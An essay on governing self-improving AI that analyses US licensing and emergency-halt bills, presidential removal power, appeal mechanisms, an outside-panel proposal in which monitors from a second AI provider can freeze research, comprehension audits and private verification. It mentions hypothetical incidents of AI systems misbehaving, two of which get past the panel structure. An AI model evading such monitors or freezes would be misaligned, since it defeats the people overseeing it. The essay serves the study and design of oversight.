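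Limits on inputs are easier to apply in advance. CAISI could cap the chips a company uses for a training run, or for experiments that AI systems carry out. But if labor and computing power matter equally to research, as in Cotra's calculation, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so halving the computing power for experiments would slow algorithmic progress by only about 29 percent. Halving the pace would require a cut of three quarters. Capping only the chips for training runs would not stop algorithms from improving.

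The oversight requirement depends on what "meaningful" means. If one employee approves 480 AI-run experiments in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of one minute of attention. A rule could instead specify which decisions a person must make, such as choosing the training goals, and how much time and information they must have.

These limits differ from a training permit because a company could start any run that stayed within them. But an official who sets the limits could still delay a successor model without refusing it. If CAISI let one lab triple its capability index each year and let an equal rival only double it, the first lab's index could be 2.25 times its rival's after two years. A uniform limit would prevent that favoritism, but it would also make the leader hard to overtake, so the leader might support it. Under the draft's wording, companies would specify their own limits,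 so CAISI's power to favor one company would depend largely on whether it could reject the limits that companies proposed.

The draft's worst weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. A law signed in July 2027 would take full effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. In 18 months, research output grows eightfold if it doubles every six months, and 512-fold if it doubles every two months, so the limits on automated research could take effect after companies had already automated it.

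The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is more modest. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would require CAISI to track how far AI systems develop later models on their own. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Monitoring would not give anyone the power to block a model, but CAISI would struggle to set a sensible growth limit without it.

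### The case for a power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if it presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment." He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." He made this argument days before the government used a blocking power against Anthropic.

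Separating the assessment from the decision is the most useful part of the proposal. If outside testers publish their findings first, an official who blocks a harmless model, or clears a dangerous one for a friend, has to contradict them in public. Amodei's word "deter" also leaves room for fines or liability, which don't require an official to approve each model. But the power he described covers only deployment, so a company could still train a successor and use it for research.

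Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily comply with such a law, but groups that don't sell models also support a binding power. On September 16, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations of models before both internal and external deployment, and for states to keep the right to go further.

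The coalition demands standards, which the government can impose without requiring licenses. A licensing law bars anyone from acting until an official agrees, whereas a binding standard lets companies act if they comply and lets the government punish those that don't. Binding standards give officials less power over each company, but punishment comes too late if the first violation causes a catastrophe or allows a model to be stolen. The case for requiring permission is therefore strongest for the few irreversible steps.

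Schiff emphasized inspection in September, before he introduced a licensing bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is some evidence that audits are practical, but it also fits the suspicion that companies prefer the bill that binds them least.

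### The case against licensing

One objection is that nobody yet knows how to administer the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A license based on an unreliable test would give companies a government endorsement for dangerous models and officials an excuse to refuse safe ones. The problem would be worse for training permits, since there would be no model to test. Supporters can reply that regulators often develop their methods on the job, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, though the commission's history isn't entirely reassuring.

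Licensing may also favor established companies, as Stigler's theory predicts, because a startup with one product can run out of money while waiting for a decision. The bills partly avoid this by covering only the most advanced models or the largest companies. That protection would weaken as ordinary developers began building models as capable as today's most advanced ones, unless the regulator kept raising the threshold.

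Critics also fear how a government would use the power to license or block AI models. Courts have faced a similar problem with licenses to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code, partly because the rules gave officials nearly unlimited discretion and no adequate review. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision settled little. An order to withhold a model's code or weights from publication would still be open to the same challenge, though a limit on how many chips a company may use for training looks much less like a limit on speech.

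Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, though for different reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Many critics objected less to federal oversight than to Congress's proposal to take away the states' power to regulate AI in exchange.

The objections are a better argument for a narrow licensing requirement than for none. Liability and audits can handle most models, and even a perfect licensing law wouldn't stop a foreign lab. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and an auditor who sees a disaster coming needs to be able to alert an official with the power to stop it. The worry about favoritism is harder to answer, because it depends on who can dismiss that official.

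### Why a Commerce Department regulator answers to the president

The president appoints the Commerce Secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the Secretary for any reason. A president who wanted a competitor's model blocked, or a donor's model approved, could replace a Secretary who refused. The Secretary controls the department's staff and budget requests. When administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in 2026, it lacked the legal independence to refuse.

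Congress has considered giving this authority to other bodies. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an "independent oversight body," according to a summary from Blumenthal's office. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would put testing in the Energy Department, whose Secretary the president can also dismiss, and it has become harder for Congress to make an agency independent.

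The traditional method was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which suggested a broad power to dismiss all executive officials. President Franklin Roosevelt later dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mostly made rules and judged cases, as a legislature or a court does, and so didn't have to obey the president.

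For decades Congress relied on that ruling when it set up regulators. The Court began narrowing it in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), which held that Congress could not protect the sole director of a powerful agency from being fired at will by the president. The majority left room for such protection for multi-member expert bodies without substantial executive power and for lower-ranking officials with limited duties. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Court let President Trump keep dismissed members of two labor boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. It distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity."

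*Trump v. Slaughter* brought the dispute back to the FTC. In March 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Roosevelt had given a similar reason for firing an FTC commissioner under the same statute. In September the Court voted six to three to keep Slaughter out of office during the case, and asked the parties to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At the December hearing, most of the justices sounded ready to side with the president.

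Anyone designing an agency to approve AI models now has to plan for a president who can dismiss its leaders at will. An agency that writes binding rules, investigates companies and imposes fines exercises the kind of executive power that the Supreme Court has been returning to presidents. Calling the agency independent in the statute would not protect its leaders. Copying the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't either, since the Court treated the Fed as a special case with its own history.

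Congress can still give AI approvals some insulation from the president by creating a commission with several members and staggered terms. A president who wanted to control it would have to dismiss members publicly and get the Senate to confirm their successors, which takes longer than calling a Secretary. But a limit on how many members can come from one party doesn't force a president to fill the other party's seats. Trump's dismissals left the FTC without any Democrats.

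Protecting the technical staff is more promising than protecting the leaders. Ordinary civil servants who run tests don't make final decisions, so rules against firing them without cause are more likely to survive. Congress could also require the agency to publish the staff's findings even when its head disagrees, which would leave the president in control of the decision but not the evidence. MONITOR and FRONTIER achieve something similar by using outside testers, provided the regulator can't pick whichever tester gives the answer it wants.

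The strongest protection would be to let a judge make the final decision, because a president can't dismiss federal judges. An agency that wanted to halt a company for more than a few days would have to prove its case in court. This would guard companies against arbitrary refusals, but it wouldn't guard against an agency approving a dangerous model to please the president, unless the law also let outsiders challenge approvals.

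### Tools for contesting a decision

Contestability means that those affected by a decision can challenge it before someone independent who can reverse it. Congress can provide this in several ways, even if the president controls the approver.

Published standards let a company predict the regulator's decisions and let everyone compare them. The standards depend on good measurements, so the missing test methods weaken this tool too. A judge can do little to enforce a standard as vague as "unacceptably dangerous". A regulator could instead publish a threshold, such as how much a model may help an amateur with a cyberattack, and keep the test questions secret.

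Written reasons matter because, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. In June, officials gave different explanations for the order against Fable 5. A requirement for signed reasons would have forced the Commerce Department to choose one and to describe what Anthropic had to fix.

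Judicial review is the only tool here that can reverse a decision without the approver's or the president's agreement. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions by most federal agencies. A company could probably use it against decisions under any of the four bills unless Congress provided otherwise. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from that kind of review, which left Anthropic with much narrower legal arguments in June. An AI law should state plainly that the exemption doesn't apply. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but they don't specify there what that includes.

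Even fast court cases are slow compared with AI development. In May 2024, TikTok challenged the law forcing its sale or ban. The case took more than eight months, even though Congress had sent such cases straight to an appeals court and the Supreme Court ruled a week after hearing arguments. If output doubles every two months, a lab held back for eight months would fall behind by a factor of 16. Judges therefore need the power to suspend an order before they fully decide the case.

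Classified evidence can make an appeal meaningless, as it nearly did for Oppenheimer. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms near a naval site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence on a company's behalf, and require an unclassified summary for everyone else. Officials can often make their case in public when a judge insists, and the Supreme Court decided the TikTok case without using the classified material.

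Time limits keep a regulator from refusing a license simply by delaying. Two existing laws let companies proceed if the government doesn't act in time. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration stops it, and large companies may complete a merger after a similar waiting period unless the government demands more information or sues. The riskiest training runs should not be approved by default in this way, because an overworked or deliberately underfunded agency would let them through. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, suggests an alternative. The Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period and then either issue the license or go to court and prove its case. If an AI regulator missed its deadline, the case could likewise go automatically to a judge, with the run on hold for a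 few more days.

Congress can't easily override an official's decision. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can't do so by a vote of its own. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. A president who had ordered the decision would be unlikely to sign its repeal. The faster procedure that Congress uses to cancel regulations excludes rules aimed at a particular company. Congress can, however, require advance notice and a waiting period, as it did when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to license a new civilian use. That works for general policies, such as a new growth limit, but not for a single run.

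An expiry date stops a president from using the veto to preserve a power, because the power lapses unless both houses vote to renew it. The renewal must not be left to the president, since presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. An expiry date of two or three years would suit a technology that changes this quickly, although a gridlocked Congress might let a good law lapse.

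Inspectors general investigate agencies from inside and report to Congress. They can obtain documents that a company suing the agency might never see, and could check whether the approver had treated similar applicants alike. They can't reverse a decision, and they can be dismissed too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to order reinstatement.

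State laws give some oversight of AI to officials whom no president can dismiss. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three Commerce bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would also have overridden them, barring states for three years from regulating the development of models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state law made it harmful on balance. Supporters of a single federal rule worry about what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

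States may also regulate training before Congress does. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill by state Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

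A cap on the share of a lab's chips used for automated research lets a lab that doubles its chips double that research. An office that resets the caps four times a year would have many chances to favor someone. State officials can be captured too, so using state law to check Washington creates another body that needs oversight. State law is still valuable because a federal official who approved a dangerous run would not have the final say.

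### Stopping first and reviewing later

Most of these tools take time, and a model that is attacking hospitals would need to be stopped before a hearing could be held. The Kill Switch Act prioritizes speed by letting one Secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials, even if they disagree.

A simple comparison helps to show when officials should act before a review. Let *q* be the chance that a model really is dangerous, *h* the harm it would then do each day, and *c* the daily cost of stopping a harmless model. If a review takes *T* days, waiting for it has an expected cost of *qhT*, and stopping first has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*cT*. Stopping first is better when:

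*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

With a 10 percent chance of danger, officials should stop the model before reviewing it if a day of harm would be more than nine times as bad as a day of lost use. The length of the review doesn't change this threshold, but a longer review makes a mistake worse. At that probability, stopping first wastes an expected 12.6 days of use if the review takes 14 days and 162 days if it takes 180. A quick review therefore reduces the expected loss from using emergency powers, which gives officials who want to act fast their own reason to support it.

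The calculation assumes that officials estimate the danger honestly, but a president who wanted to punish a company could claim that *q* was high. Federal courts have long dealt with a similar problem. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days, and the judge can extend it only for good reason. An emergency order against an AI model could likewise expire after two weeks unless the government persuaded a judge to continue it.

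Training runs rarely need such speed, since a review can happen before the run starts, and an unfinished model inside a data center usually does less harm per day than one in public use. The exception is a model that is already misbehaving. Halting its training leaves open the decision about whether to continue, because engineers can save a copy and resume later.

The remaining danger is repeated emergency orders. A single 14-day halt of all research does limited damage, but if output doubles every two months, four consecutive halts would put a previously equal rival nearly 90 percent ahead. The law should forbid a second emergency order based on the same evidence.

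## A proposal for an outside panel that signs off each new model

None of the four bills in Congress would require a company to get permission before it starts training a successor model. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) sets out a plan from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for companies whose AI systems carry out research. A person would have to approve each successor before training began, and if a monitoring system halted the work, only a member of an outside panel could let it resume.

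Ginns and colleagues first considered a moratorium. It would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and others could verify that they complied, and no such agreement is in sight. They also doubt that older forms of regulation can handle AI. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and finance have assumed that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible for it. The 737 MAX showed that people can fail to understand even an aircraft.

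### Who decides what

Before an AI system begins a project, human researchers sort its expected actions into risk tiers, and each action's tier determines who has to approve it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Routine research | Nobody case by case, because people approve it in advance |
| Changes that are harder to reverse | People who have read a written case, plus a monitor from a second AI provider |
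| Creating or promoting a successor model | A person, every time |
| Freezing a run | Any of the monitoring systems |
| Lifting a freeze | A human on the external panel |

The second row covers changes to the next model's training process or to the tests used to evaluate it. "Creating" a successor means training it, and "promoting" it presumably means replacing the current model with it, so the rule also covers internal use. Selling the model to customers could still require a separate release approval.

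The panel's power depends on who may sign off on a successor. An employee's signature would satisfy the words "human sign-off," as well as the statement that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. If employees may sign, the company keeps approval authority until something triggers a freeze, whereas the panel holds that authority in full if only its members may sign. Even if employees may sign, the panel has a veto in practice once a run is frozen, because it can stop the successor by never answering.

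The panel would report to a government body and need not go through the company's board. At OpenAI, a director learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and directors who know that little can't pass on a warning. The panel would be better informed because a copy of the full record of the AI's actions would be kept outside the company. However, the directors would still be responsible for the company even though they could not restart its research.

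### Five hypothetical incidents

Ginns and colleagues worked through five imagined incidents, modeled on how AI systems have behaved in experiments. The structure stopped three before they took effect, but not the other two.

The designers were candid to publish this result about their own structure, but it can't show how often the structure would fail in practice, because they chose the incidents and worked out the results in theory. The harm from a late stop also varies greatly. Sign-off at the next generation gives people another chance to find a badly trained model and discard it before anyone uses it, but they can't recall weights that have already left the company.

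The incidents were also a poor test of the people in the structure, because they came from the behavior of AI systems. A test of whether the panel could resist capture would have to include cases like a member who hopes for a job at the company, or a minister who wants a critic's lab to stay frozen until after an election.

### A new chokepoint

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 and restarted its largest run when its own leaders were ready. Under the plan, the panel would decide when a company could restart a frozen run, and it could use that power unfairly without refusing anything.

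Suppose monitors freeze a lab's research ten times a year, mostly because of false alarms. The lab loses 10 days if the panel takes a day to lift each freeze, and 70 if it takes a week. If output doubles every two months, the extra 60 days would put an otherwise equal rival ahead by a factor of about two. The real gap would be smaller, since a freeze would usually stop only one project. Still, repeated slow replies would be harder to challenge than a refusal, because each delay might have an innocent explanation.

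The second AI provider would also gain some of this power, since its monitor must agree to everything that isn't routine. Only a few companies could supply a model good enough for the job, and most of them would be the applicant's competitors. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to accept this arrangement or the law would have to impose it.

A separate panel for each company would limit the damage any one panel could do. But each panel's members would work with the same engineers for years and might come to see problems as the company does, as happened with the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing. A single panel could compare applicants and treat them alike, but everyone would depend on it.

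Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, raises this problem at the global level. In September, more than 30 countries, most of them European, backed a call for mandatory testing before deployment and suggested exploring a new international institution. Komaitis considers the testing essential but wants to build expertise in many places before creating an institution above them. The internet, for example, has no single governing organization. One body develops technical standards, while regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks and devices.

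The comparison works better for gathering evidence than for making decisions. Networks can adopt a new standard gradually, but a training run either starts or doesn't, and someone has to make the final decision. Several institutions could examine the same application and publish their views before one panel decided. The panel would then find it harder to refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one without explaining itself.

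### Who sits on the panel, and who sets its work

The plan is strongest on evidence, one of the six questions for judging an approver, because neither the AI nor the company's managers produce the record of what the AI did. The applicant still writes the case for a risky change, but the panel could compare it with the record.

The question about standards is harder because there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement. Researchers would have to answer the same question whenever they sorted actions into tiers. If they worked for the company, they would have a reason to call as much as possible routine.

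*Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes changes to an AI system and an automatic gate decides whether each candidate should replace the version in use. The paper recommends a stricter separation, in which whoever sets the goals and risk limits is separate from whoever builds the part that proposes changes, and an independent reviewer has the power to promote a candidate or halt the process. The experiments did not test this recommendation. Applied to the panel, it would let the company propose the tiers but require someone else to approve them.

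The company could easily capture a panel it appointed. A panel appointed by the government body it reports to would be only as independent as that body, and in the United States the president could probably dismiss the body's leaders. Different institutions could instead each appoint some of the members for fixed terms, as with the approvers of a shared key. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) suggests a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. Organizers usually select such assemblies by lottery, so nobody can pack them. An assembly could reasonably decide how fast AI should advance or what risks are acceptable, but it would be badly suited to deciding at short notice whether a particular run could resume.

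The plan requires "a human" from the panel to lift a freeze, so one member could do it alone. That is too few, because a company would need to win over only one member, and a larger panel would give it more people to try. A three-of-five rule, like the one for shared keys, would be much safer. One member could be enough for small freezes, provided the others learned of the decision immediately and any of them could reverse it.

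### Can the approvers understand what they sign?

The panel would get much of its information from the company's researchers, who may not fully understand the work themselves. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results. A person can do all of that without understanding the results. At OpenAI, AI agents' output per researcher, measured in days of work, rose elevenfold in five months. If researchers' own hours stayed the same, they could give each day of the agents' work only about an eleventh as much attention as before.

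*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes people inside the labs. An Anthropic employee described days when "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how people review code in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose 183 percent. Throughout that period, another person formally reviewed about 80 percent of submissions with no detectable AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier level, and to 36 percent for submissions with signs of AI use. Reviewers may have written as many comments as before and spread them over nearly three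 times as much code.

This evidence is indirect, because fewer comments might mean better code and the leading labs don't work in public. Still, the share of submissions that were reviewed barely changed while the number of comments fell, which shows why counting approvals would be a poor way to measure oversight.

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors based in the lab choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people who made it, then call a meeting at short notice. Those people spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what they did, why they did it, and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

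Somebody on the staff must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The staff must deeply understand the design, the software and the research process, and know the results well. They don't have to explain the inner causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry can.

If the contribution fails its audit, the staff must pause its development and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until they fix the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose permission to release anything. The auditors therefore also have limited power to block both training and release.

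How many audits would a lab need? If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits a quarter give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. At 5 percent, the chance falls to 58 percent, and raising it to 99 percent takes 90 audits a quarter. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on suspicious cases.

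Random audits are a good way to detect that a lab has generally stopped understanding its work, but they are less useful to a panel deciding on one successor model. If the model depends on 200 contributions and nobody properly understands ten of them, seventeen random audits would find, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Before voting, the panel would need auditors to concentrate on the changes that matter most to that model.

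No frontier lab has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading standards as immature. Qualified auditors are scarce, and most depend on the labs for access. The exemption for a model's inner workings is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what an approver would want to know. A team could pass by explaining exactly how it plans to train a successor, even if it had little idea what the successor would do.

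The audits examine the company's staff, but the panel's members need to understand the case too. An auditor could ask them to explain, without AI help, the main risks of a model they had just approved. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision, so even an occasional examination might help. According to *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, the risk of rubber-stamping also rises with the share of applications that succeed. The paper's automatic gate kept the existing version in 42 percent of decisions. Members of a panel that approved nearly everything would have much less reason to expect a problem in the next application and would probably read it less closely.

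### Appealing a refusal

If the government body that the panel reports to both appointed its members and heard appeals against it, that body would be judging its own choices, and any political pressure on it would affect both the appointments and the appeals. Instead, a separate group of experts could reconsider the technical evidence within a few days, and a court could then decide whether the panel had followed its rules. People who think the panel has approved a dangerous run should have the same right to appeal as a company that was refused.

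Comprehension audits offer a partial model for such a panel. An audit review board hears appeals. It can assign a new team of auditors, though Bodkin and colleagues would rather it relied on the original meeting, so that staff don't get time to study. The board could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team, but an internal team would leave the company judging complaints about its own audits. The board also supervises the auditors, which gives it some reason to defend them.

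Any restrictions stay in force during such an appeal. That is the safer rule for a lab that may not understand what it is building, but it makes a deadline essential. The panel's freezes also need a deadline, because the run stays stopped until the panel decides. If the panel missed its deadline, the case could go automatically to the appeal body with the freeze still in place, so neither side would gain by waiting.

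### Dean Ball's case for checking without a veto

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, recommended a much lighter approach in February 2026, even though he expected rapid progress. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, his cautious forecast was noticeably better models every one or two months, compared with every three or four at the time. His boldest forecast was superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of the start of serious automated research.

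Ball nevertheless opposed imposing safety and security standards on the labs then. He doubted that officials could design good ones and thought they would probably make existing practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. He therefore considered trusting the labs "the best option on the table," but did not want to trust them blindly.

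California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Neither law provided for anyone to check in advance that the companies did what they had promised. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law. Ball took no position on the accusation because he was advising an organization writing a report on the law, but he argued that no trusted institution existed to settle it.

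Ball wanted private bodies of experts to verify whether labs follow their own safety and security policies, and to report their findings publicly and privately. Federal agencies would oversee these bodies, which could also help develop technical standards and advise the government on the effects of automated research. He modeled the proposal on financial auditing, in which private firms check companies' accounts against rules written by a private nonprofit under a federal regulator. He argued that private bodies would be better than government offices at recruiting experts and using new technology.

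Congress might not need to act, because an insurer could require a lab to pass verification before covering some of its legal liability. Ball disclosed that he advised an AI insurance startup and held a small stake in it. He also had ties to two organizations that promote independent verification. These interests are a reason to look for support from people who don't share them, though they don't refute his argument.

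Verifiers of this kind would have no power over training or release, so a captured verifier could mislead the public but not block a competitor. This is their main advantage over an outside panel. The advantage would shrink if labs could not operate without insurance, because failing verification would then work much like a panel's refusal to approve a model. Ball himself warned that the industry might capture the verifiers, and that verification might become too expensive for new companies or turn into box-checking.

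The larger weakness is that each lab writes the policy it will be checked against. A lab with a demanding policy could fail where one with a vague policy would easily pass. Verification would have helped in the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, but only because that threshold was fairly specific.

A report without a veto also seems slow if, as Ball forecasts, a lab produces a new model every month or two. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at that pace a lab would produce at least one more model before the report was finished. Gillian Hadfield, whose work on private regulation Ball builds on, coauthored the paper on comprehension audits, which goes further because a failed audit stops work.

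An outside panel could borrow from both approaches. It could hold a successor model, up to a fixed time limit, until verifiers reported whether the company was following its published policy. Officials would not have to write the technical standards that Ball distrusts, and the panel would have less room to invent reasons for a refusal. A company could still make approval easier by weakening its policy, so any policy change would have to wait until after the next model.
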